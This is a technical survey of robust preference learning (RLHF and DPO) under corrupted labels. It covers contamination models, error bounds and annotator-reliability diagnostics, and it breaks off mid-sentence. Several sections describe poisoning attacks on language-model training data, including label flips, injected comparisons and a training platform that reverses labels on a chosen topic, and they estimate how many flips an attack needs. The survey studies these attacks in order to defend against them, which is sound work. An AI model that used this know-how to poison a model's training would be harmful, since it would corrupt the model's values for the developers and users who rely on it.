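# Learning from human preferences when some labels are corrupted: methods, guarantees and their limits

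## Learning from pairwise preferences and where bad labels enter

Preference learning trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games where later work uses text. Preference learning has since become a standard stage in training chatbots. Some of the choices are wrong, because annotators make mistakes or somebody reverses choices on purpose, and anyone training on the data needs to know how much these errors can change the finished model. Robust preference learning is the study of methods that limit the damage and of what can be proved about them.

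Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and prefers the answer "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" to the answer "That depends on the egg." The prompt, the two answers and the label together make one *comparison*, and a training set holds many thousands of them. The label is a single bit, so it does not record how much better the first answer is or how long the annotator hesitated.

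### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from such bits, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each answer y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

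A reward difference of 1 gives σ(1) = 0.73, so people choose the better answer 73% of the time. The figure is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for 2, and 99.3% for 5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

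Theorists usually add that the reward is linear: r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, or features, describing the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. In a language model, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, explain, φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pre-trained network. Write v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) for the feature difference, and let the label o be +1 if the annotator chose y₁ and −1 otherwise. The log-likelihood of n comparisons is then

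ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(oᵢ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩).

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. Suppose the two features are accuracy and length, with weights θ = (2, −0.5). If the first answer scores 0.8 higher on accuracy and 1.2 higher on length, the log-odds in its favour are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, which is the 73% case again. A label for the first answer adds log 0.73 = −0.31 to the log-likelihood. The opposite label adds −1.31, and maximum likelihood will adjust θ to reduce that penalty whether or not the label is corrupted.

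### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in three steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, that is, good answers that people had written out, for about 13,000 prompts.
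2. They had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts (33,000 in all), split each ranking into pairs, and fitted a reward model to the pairs with the logistic loss above.
3. They used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well on the reward model.

The last step treats the language model as a *policy* π, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In its standard form it maximizes

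E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model from the first step, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from it. The number β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy would drift towards strange answers that the reward model never saw in training and may score far too highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, whose exact solution is known:

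π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt. The Z(x) term is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π* leaves a loss of −log σ(z) for each comparison, where

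z = β · [log(π(winner | x)/π₀(winner | x)) − log(π(loser | x)/π₀(loser | x))].

This z is the *margin*: the log-odds that the model gives to the labelled winner.

Each comparison contributes to the gradient of the loss with a weight proportional to σ(−z), which is 0.02 when z = 4 and 0.98 when z = −4. Comparisons that the policy already orders as labelled therefore have little effect, while those it orders the other way get almost full weight. This is sensible when the labels are correct, but if a label is reversed, the more firmly the policy has learned the right order, the more strongly that label pushes against it.

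### Why both reduce to logistic regression

With a linear reward, the reward-fitting step of RLHF is logistic regression by construction. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that DPO reduces to the same problem when the policy is *log-linear*, meaning that π(y | x) is proportional to exp⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. The argument takes a few lines. For two answers to one prompt the normalizing constant cancels, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is ⟨θ, v⟩. If the best policy has parameter θ* and the reference policy has parameter θ₀, the DPO formula for the reward difference becomes

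β⟨θ*, v⟩ − β⟨θ₀, v⟩ = ⟨β(θ* − θ₀), v⟩.

The labels therefore follow a logistic regression on v whose true parameter is β(θ* − θ₀). To estimate the policy's parameter, we divide the regression estimate by β and add θ₀. Dividing by a small β magnifies errors. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the regression estimate becomes an error of 0.5 in the policy's parameter.

Most of the theorems in this field rest on the reduction to logistic regression. A bound on the error of logistic regression under bad labels gives one result for RLHF and another for DPO, although the step from a parameter error to a worse policy differs between them. The reduction assumes that the features φ stay fixed and that the true reward or the best policy lies exactly in the linear class, and real training breaks these assumptions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's training could also change φ, and that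 they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis.

### Where bad labels come from

Annotators sometimes make mistakes even when the reward difference is large, but under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of an error approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. Since a random answer is wrong half the time, this is equivalent to reversing 5% of labels, a *random flip rate* of η = 0.05. The predicted preference probability becomes (1 − 2η)σ(t) + η, where t is the reward difference. At t = 5, it falls from 99.3% to 94.4%.

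Many labeling errors follow patterns rather than occurring at random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias (longer answers look more helpful), confidence bias (a fluent wrong answer wins) and annotators whose standards drift over time. The first two push labels in a consistent direction, so a reward model fitted to them will learn to reward length or fluency. Errors also cluster by prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) stresses that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and under Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, a contractor who misreads one prompt with nine answers can corrupt up to 36 comparisons.

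Annotators can sincerely disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labelers did so 77.3% of the time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such differences reflect the plurality of human values rather than annotation errors. If 60% of readers prefer the short answer and the annotator is among the other 40%, the label is sincere, and whether it counts as wrong depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to serve. Better labeling procedures do not remove the problem entirely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models built on carefully curated data, reports that some preferences were still "inherently ill-defined".

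*Tampering and malicious contributors.* Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish two kinds of attack. Someone with write access to a stored dataset could carry out a *label flip* attack, which reverses existing labels. A hostile contributor could carry out a *data injection* attack, which adds new comparisons whose content and labels the attacker chooses. An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom but can search the whole dataset for the comparisons where a reversal does the most harm.

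*Automatic labellers.* Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. *TaP* (2025) compared annotators on 300 samples and found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while humans agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Higher agreement means the labels are more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If several models share a bias toward long answers, they will agree on the same wrong labels, and collecting more labels from them will not reveal the error.

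Labels can also be wrong by design. To protect annotators' privacy, a collector can reverse each label with a fixed probability before storing it, a technique known as randomized response. Zhou and colleagues analyse this case; at a privacy parameter of 1, the collector reverses 1/(e + 1), or 27%, of labels. The collector then knows η exactly, which is almost never possible otherwise. Experiments tend to create the same easy kind of noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, swaps the two answers in each comparison independently with probability η, at rates from 0 to 30%. These swaps come on top of whatever errors the public dataset already had, so even the run at η = 0 does not use clean labels.

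### Honest labels are random too

Even honest labels can be wrong, but their random errors average out, though they slow learning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for true human preferences and drew 300,000 labels from it by the Bradley–Terry rule. Although nobody had corrupted the labels, 33.6% differed from those the same model would have given without randomness. When the researchers trained smaller reward models on these noisy labels, the best achievable true reward still rose with the amount of data in much the same pattern as without the noise.

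Deliberate corruption may not average out, and it is hard to distinguish from honest labels that favour the worse answer. If 1,000 comparisons have the same feature difference and a true reward difference of 1, about 731 honest labels will favour the better answer and 269 the worse one. If an attacker reverses 50 of the 731, the counts become 681 and 319, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference falls to log(681/319) ≈ 0.76. A Bradley–Terry model with that value fits the counts perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the attack. With a hundred times more data and the same 5% of labels reversed, the estimate would still be about 0.76, but with a smaller standard error.

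Ordinary outlier removal doesn't help here. An entry of 17 metres in a table of people's heights is clearly wrong, but a preference label has only two possible values, and both can occur under the honest model. An analyst who deleted every label that contradicts the fit would discard all 319 minority labels, 269 of which are honest. The remaining 681 would be unanimous, and the estimated reward difference would diverge to infinity. The honest minority labels show how close the two answers are, so removing them adds error to the estimate.

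Agreement rates also cannot show whether disagreement comes from honest uncertainty about which answer is better or from labeling errors. Two honest annotators who face a reward difference of 1.63 each pick the better answer 83.6% of the time, so they agree on 72.6% of pairs, the rate reported for InstructGPT. Annotators who always face an obvious winner but accidentally reverse 16.4% of their labels would agree equally often. Telling these cases apart requires more information, such as repeated labels, knowledge of who supplied them, or the way different comparisons constrain the same θ.

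### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of comparisons |
| d | number of features |
| β | weight of the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO |
| z | margin: the log-odds that the model gives to the labelled winner |
| η | random flip rate: the probability that chance reverses a label, independently of everything else |
| ε | corruption fraction: the share of comparisons that an adversary may alter |
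| γ | curvature constant, 1/(2 + e^B + e^−B), for log-odds no larger than B in size |
| ξ | coverage: the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ over feature differences v |

Papers use these letters differently. Zhou and colleagues, for example, write α for the corruption fraction and keep ε for privacy.

The constants γ and ξ measure how informative the labels are. When two answers differ greatly in reward, nearly every label favors the same one, so a large difference is hard to distinguish from a very large one. As a result, γ falls from 0.20 at B = 1 to 0.0066 at B = 5. Coverage, measured by ξ, is low when the comparisons rarely vary some combination of features, because the data then provide little information about its weight. If every feature difference has length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so a model with 1,000 features has a ξ of at most 0.001 even with the best choice of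 comparisons.

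## Stating what an adversary may change

Every robustness guarantee covers a set of possible errors and attacks, defined by its *contamination model*. This model must be specified before choosing a loss or a filter, because a method that copes with one kind of corruption can fail under another kind at the same rate. For example, suppose 1% of the labels are reversed in 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 topics. Random reversals leave about one wrong label per topic, but an attacker who chooses which 100 labels to reverse can reverse every label on one topic, so that the model learns the opposite preference there.

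The models below run from weakest to strongest, and each is applied to the same example for comparison. In a large group of comparisons with the same feature difference, 70% of the stored labels favour answer A, and corruption affects up to 10% of the labels. Each model implies a different range for the *clean share*, the percentage of labels that would have favoured A without corruption.

### Random flips at a known rate

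The weakest model is random flipping at rate η, which turns a clean share p of labels favouring one response into an observed share q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, show that the best fit under the DPO loss therefore gives a preference probability that is off by 2η|p − 1/2|. Anyone who knows η can recover the clean share as p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η). With q = 0.7 and η = 0.1, for example, p is 0.6/0.8 = 75%. This correction multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 here and 5 at η = 0.4, but enough labels can make that error arbitrarily small.

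In ordinary classification, the error rate can depend on the true class. An annotator may label 10% of cats as dogs but 30% of dogs as cats. Liang and colleagues remark that such *class-conditional* noise is equivalent to symmetric noise in preference data, because swapping the positions of the two answers also swaps the correct label. Suppose an annotator errs in 30% of cases when the first answer is better and in 10% when the second is. If a coin toss decides the order, the better answer comes first half the time, so the overall flip rate is 20% whichever answer is better.

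Changing the order in which answers are shown works only if the error depends on position. An annotator who overlooks good short answers 30% of the time and good long answers 10% will favour long answers whichever order they appear in.

### Flips whose rate depends on the example

To cover that annotator, the flip rate must become a function η(x) of the prompt and the two answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that a fixed rate is unrealistic because annotation errors depend on what the annotator is reading. In their model the observed probability is (1 − η(x))p + η(x)(1 − p), which is the same formula as before with a separate rate for each example.

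When the flip rate η(x) can vary freely, the labels alone do not determine the clean share. If 60% of labels favour A, the clean share may be 60% with no flips, or 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%. Xu and colleagues therefore make η(x) a function of a few measurable features, such as the lengths of the answers. Another option is to cap the rate at some η_max below one half, which gives *Massart noise*, also called bounded noise. With a cap of 10%, the clean share in the running example lies between 70% and 75%. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) ranks *Tsybakov noise* as looser still, since it allows rates arbitrarily close to one half.

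Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, point out that Massart noise breaks algorithms tuned to one fixed error rate, even though it never adds more errors to an example than random flips at rate η_max would. For example, if the correction formula above is applied with η = 0.1 to an example whose labels are clean and 95% in favour of A, it returns 1.06, which is not a valid probability. In a synthetic test with two clusters of data and a different error rate in each, Chen and colleagues found that logistic regression could settle on a direction almost at right angles to the true one.

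Their example of how such noise arises fits preference data well. An agency distributes items at random among labellers, some of whom are untrustworthy. The untrustworthy labellers can assign any label they like, but only to the items they receive. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, describe Massart noise in the same way, as an adversary who controls a random share of the labels and cannot adapt to the data drawn. They prove that one can learn a linear classifier under this noise with about as many samples as the best known methods need under random flips. Their guarantee covers only which side of the boundary an example falls on, and it assumes that no example lies close to the boundary. Preference data contain many near-ties, and training a policy also requires the size of the reward difference.

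### Huber contamination

Peter Huber's model, from 1964, draws each data point from the mixture

(1 − ε) · clean distribution + ε · bad distribution,

where the bad distribution is arbitrary. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe the adversary as oblivious: it fixes the bad distribution without seeing the clean points, and it can only add bad points, never delete good ones. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, apply the model to labels alone. Each label is honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution, which may differ from one comparison to the next.

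A bad label need not be a reversal. The attacker can write "A" every time, whatever an honest annotator would have said. If b is the share of bad labels that favour A, then q = (1 − ε)p + εb, and since b can be anything from 0 to 1,

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε).

With q = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the clean share lies between 66.7% and 77.8%. Manski and Molinari (2008) give these bounds for any yes-or-no survey answer in *Skip sequencing*, a study of questionnaire design. They also explain that the same bounds follow if each true answer has its own chance, up to ε, of being misreported. For labels alone, Huber contamination is therefore only slightly broader than Massart noise, because it lets the errors favour one answer. It is much broader when applied to whole comparisons, because the bad distribution can contain any prompts and answers.

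### Strong contamination

Under strong contamination the adversary sees the data first. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, nature draws n clean samples, and the adversary inspects them, removes up to εn and puts arbitrary points in their place. Zhou and colleagues, in their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, use a version restricted to labels: the adversary inspects the dataset and then sets at most εn labels as it pleases. This is equivalent to a *flip budget* of K = εn, since setting a label to the value it already has changes nothing. (For feedback that arrives in rounds, the budget is usually a total over the whole run, as in Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*.)

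In the running example, the adversary may have switched ten labels in every hundred to A, or ten away from it, so A's share before corruption lies between 60% and 80%. More importantly, the adversary can now concentrate its changes on chosen comparisons. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that picks out the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. In the dataset with 100 topics, suppose 70 of the 100 labels on one topic favour the better answer. Reversing 40 of those leaves 30 labels for the better answer and 70 against it. This changes only 0.4% of the dataset's labels, and none on the other 99 topics.

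A guarantee against strong contamination also covers Huber contamination at nearly the same ε, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes. The number of bad points in a Huber-contaminated dataset is random, so the strong adversary needs a slightly larger budget to reproduce it. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the expected number is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and a strong adversary with a budget of 10.9% can reproduce all but about one in a thousand such datasets. A guarantee against Huber contamination gives no comparable coverage of strong contamination.

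### Flips, edits and injections

The models above describe how the adversary chooses its targets. It also matters which part of a record it can change.

*Label flips* leave the prompts, the answers and the size of the dataset unchanged. Yang and colleagues showed in their attack paper that, in log-linear DPO, reversing one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector of length β‖v‖, whatever the current policy. Here v is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, so if each of those has length at most 1, the shift has length at most 2β. To make training end at a particular policy, an attacker must cancel the clean data's gradient at that policy. If that gradient has length 20 and β = 0.1, this takes at least 100 flips. Even with no limit on flips, the attacker may fail, because flips can use only the feature differences already in the dataset.

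*Edits* change the answers or the prompt. An attacker might insert false statements into a preferred answer and leave the label alone, so that an honest label is now attached to a comparison no annotator saw. In the linear model, an edit changes v, so it can distort the measured coverage of the data as well as the apparent meaning of the labels. A method whose proof assumes clean features has no guarantee against edits. Unlike flips, edits also let an attacker plant a rare phrase in a prompt.

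*Injections* add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this attack on both RLHF and DPO, and leaves flipping to future work. According to Yang and colleagues' account of that analysis, the number of injected comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. An injected label also has less effect than a flip, which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. With 700 labels for A and 300 for B, an attacker can produce a tie by flipping 200 labels or injecting 400. The injected labels make up 400/1,400, or 28.6%, of the final dataset, and this share is the ε to use in a bound. Huber's model covers a contributor who cannot see the other data, but one who can read the dataset first and tailor the additions to it requires the strong model.

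### The same name for different adversaries

Papers on preference learning do not use these names consistently. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) say they use the Huber model in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, but they formally assume strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects the dataset and then modifies up to a share ε of it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, make essentially the same assumption in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* and call it strong. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use neither name in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* and require their bounds to hold for every possible set of K flipped labels.

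| Work | Term in the paper | Attacker sees the data first? | What can change | Standard name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Huber contamination | yes | labels and features | strong |
| Nika and colleagues | strong contamination | yes | labels and features | strong |
| Zhou and colleagues, *Square χPO* | Huber corruption | no | labels | Huber, labels only |
| Zhou and colleagues, unified analysis | label corruption | yes | labels | strong, labels only |
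| Yang and colleagues, defence paper | label-flip attack | yes, in effect | up to K labels | strong, labels only |

Comparing the "Huber" bounds of Mandal and colleagues with those of *Square χPO* would be a mistake, because the first set holds against a far more capable attacker. Papers can also measure error against different baselines. Yang and colleagues measure the distance to the policy that DPO would have learned from the unattacked dataset, so their bound doesn't count any honest mistakes already in that dataset as errors.

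### Why a bias floor is unavoidable

Under Huber contamination, no amount of data brings the error down to zero. Consider two situations at ε = 0.1:

- The clean share is 66.7%, and every bad label favours A. The observed share is 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 = 70%.
- The clean share is 77.8%, and every bad label favours B. The observed share is 0.9 × 0.778 = 70%.

The labels have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart. The true reward difference is log 2 = 0.69 in the first and log 3.5 = 1.25 in the second, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.28 in one of them. Collecting more labels shrinks the standard error but does not narrow the range from 66.7% to 77.8%. An error bound must therefore contain a *bias floor*, a term that depends on ε and does not shrink with n. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same argument for the mean of a normal distribution,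 using two means about ε apart and a bad distribution for each that makes the mixtures identical. The floor is at least as high under strong contamination, but there is no floor when labels are flipped at random at a known rate.

Two clean probabilities can produce the same labels whenever they differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.11 at ε = 0.1. The resulting uncertainty in the reward difference depends on where the comparison falls on the logistic curve. If 95% of labels favour A at the same ε, the clean share may be anything from 94.4% to 100%, so the reward difference is at least 2.83 and has no upper limit. Theorems exclude unbounded reward differences by assuming the bound B on the log-odds, which also sets the curvature constant γ.

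Poor coverage also raises the minimum error. Two values of a feature's weight are indistinguishable if the probabilities they imply differ by no more than 0.11 on every comparison in the data. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so if no comparison varies the feature by more than 0.1, weights that differ by 4.4 can give identical labels after corruption.

### The limit at one half

At ε = 1/2 the ratio ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, so any two clean probabilities can produce the same labels. A may win 90% of the time in half the data and 10% of the time in the other half, and nothing in the data identifies the uncorrupted half. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) notes the general rule that no single estimate can have a worst-case guarantee once outliers exceed one half. Random flips at η = 1/2 also remove all information about p, because the observed share is then 50%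 whatever p is. A *known* flip rate above one half would be harmless, since one could reverse all the labels.

When a comparison is close, corrupting far fewer than half of the labels can overturn the majority. Under Huber contamination, a clean majority p can be overturned once ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is 28.6% for p = 0.7 but only 9.1% for p = 0.55. If an attacker can choose which labels to flip, flipping 5% of the labels in a group with a 55% majority is enough to produce a tie.

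### Matching the model to the data's history

The right model depends on who had access to the data and when. Most datasets have several kinds of error at once, and it pays to keep them apart. With 5% random slips and 1% hostile labels, counting all 6% as ε makes the bias floor about six times as high as ε = 0.01 would, whereas a corrected loss can deal with the random 5% if their rate is known. (If the random flips are privacy noise, it also matters whether the attacker acts before or after them, as Zhou and colleagues show in both papers.)

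| Who could touch the data | Stage | What can change | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector adding privacy noise | before storage | labels, at a set rate | random flips, η known |
| Honest annotators who slip occasionally | labelling | labels, whatever the content | random flips, η estimated |
| Honest annotators facing long or difficult answers | labelling | labels, more often on some examples | example-dependent flips; Massart if a cap below one half is credible |
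| Automatic labeller with a consistent bias | labelling | labels, perhaps most of them on some kinds of example | example-dependent flips with no cap |
| Hostile annotators who receive random items | labelling | labels on those items | Huber, labels only; ε is their share of the items |
| Hostile annotators who choose their items | labelling | labels on the items they pick | strong, labels only |
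| Contributors who cannot see the other data | collection | added comparisons | Huber |
| Contributors who can read the dataset first | collection | added comparisons | strong |
| Someone who can edit stored labels | storage | up to K labels | strong, labels only; ε = K/n |
| Someone who can edit whole records | storage | prompts, answers and labels | strong |
| Operator of the training platform | training | anything, including the training code | strong at best; no natural limit on ε |

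## Telling ordinary annotator noise from deliberate corruption

An annotator may go against the majority by mistake, because two answers are nearly equal, because they sincerely hold a minority view, or because they are deliberately reversing the label. The remedy depends on the cause, and only deliberate reversal calls for a defence against an attacker.

Suppose 60 of 100 labels on one comparison favour answer A. Any of the four causes can produce this count:

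- Slips: 75% of labels would favour A without errors, and annotators press the wrong button 30% of the time, so A gets 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%.
- Near-tie: everyone sees the same small reward difference of log 1.5 = 0.41 and picks A 60% of the time.
- Minority view: 60 annotators firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.
- Deliberate reversal: 75 annotators chose A, and an attacker reversed 15 of their labels.

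### Why one label per comparison cannot settle it

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little such counts reveal. They describe a comparison by three numbers. The average preference μ counts a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, so μ = 0.2 in the example. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, and α is the share of responses that would have been "tie" or "can't say" if the form had allowed it. When each annotator gives one anonymous forced choice, the labels determine μ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies

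α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits them equally well. With μ = 0.2, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ can be as high as 0.96. More labels of the same kind give a better estimate of μ but leave these ranges as wide as before.

The theorem covers attackers indirectly, because a hostile annotator who always reverses the honest answer produces the same data as someone with a firm opposite preference. A weight fitted to each comparison is ambiguous in the same way. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, a weight of one half can mean a genuine tie or something else.

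### What to record besides the label

The easiest addition is a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator, which most of the tests below need. It lets a collector ask the same person the same question twice. In the example, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If slips or a near-tie caused the split, a single annotator will also contradict their own earlier answer 48% of the time, whereas annotators in two camps with firm opposing views will never contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate of self-contradiction equals τ/2. If annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56.

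Repeats work only if annotators don't remember their first answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 500 repeats cost an extra $250. This many repeats is enough to assess annotators but not individual comparisons. The guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single labels to classify one comparison with 95% confidence when τ and α each lie 0.13 from the decision threshold. Their simulations needed at most 64 repeated pairs and 512 single labels, but even that is more than anyone collects for one comparison, so repeats have to be pooled over many comparisons of the same kind.

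Other records separate causes that repeats leave mixed together:

| Cause | Same annotator asked again | "Tie" option offered | Questions with known answers | Where the contrary labels fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually corrects it | little change | scattered errors | anywhere, more often on hard items |
| Near-tie | often switches | many choose it | passes | where the answers are close in quality |
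| Minority view | gives the same answer | little change | passes on questions of fact | contested topics, often shared with other annotators |
| Hostile annotator | gives the same answer | little change | fails only where the questions cover the target | the target topic |

Repeating questions and offering a tie option cannot distinguish an annotator who sincerely disagrees from one who deliberately corrupts labels, because both stick to their answers. Telling them apart requires factual questions on the suspect topic or evidence that does not depend on opinions, such as timing. Someone who chooses between two 300-word answers in two seconds has not read them, and several accounts that start contradicting everyone else on one topic in the same week deserve a closer look. If an attacker altered labels in storage, asking the original annotators again can reveal the change, since their new answers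 will not match the stored ones.

### What the published noise rates measure

Researchers have measured "noise" in preference data in several ways, and the results are not comparable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates a noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier not trained on that sample and flags strong conflicts. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The 39% is therefore a rate of conflict with a classifier, and no human judged those labels to be wrong. Each sample is a single prompt and answer, so a good answer that lost to a slightly better one may look mislabelled. The same procedure flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 47.8% of SHP, which draws on Reddit votes.

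In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer in two preference datasets as safe or unsafe. It rated 82.2% of the *preferred* answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the *rejected* answers in HH-RLHF safe. These figures are not error rates, because PKU-SafeRLHF's labels pick the safer of two answers, both of which may be harmful, and a rejection in HH-RLHF often means that the answer was less helpful. A developer who reads "preferred" as "safe" would therefore see mass label reversal even though the annotators had correctly answered the question they were asked.

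Human re-annotation gives lower figures for HH-RLHF than the classifier did. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a second annotation of 400 items from that dataset as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. It agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common each category was, that kappa corresponds to matching labels on about 70% of items.

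Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied datasets in which several people had labelled every comparison. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where they expressed only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read a sample of the disputed comparisons and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of both. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement looks like taste or ambiguity, although the researchers judged the causes themselves. If a saboteur had always chosen the longer answer, the resulting disagreements would also have been attributed to length.

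### The 18.6% of flipped harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which paid online participants rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants were not comparing answers. The calculation went as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy.
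2. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variance of that person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings.
3. They split the annotators at the median of this *inconsistency ratio*.
4. For each prompt they repeatedly drew five annotators from one half, took the majority verdict with 50 as the threshold for "harmful", and compared it with the verdict from the whole pool.

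The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The published percentage seems to add the two counts (28 of 150 is 18.7%). A filter would keep only the more consistent half, which changes about 11% of the verdicts.

The ratio also cannot detect annotators changing their minds, because no annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will also have a high variance there. Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators makes the verdicts stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Stricter verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

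Their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, is more direct because some people rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which repeat scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference to report. Ratings can therefore be this inconsistent without an attacker. In both datasets, age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so people collecting labels cannot screen for it when recruiting.

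### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people label the same comparisons, their pattern of agreement shows who is reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. Each annotator j has a *confusion matrix*, whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that j answers k when the truth is t. The method alternates between two estimates:

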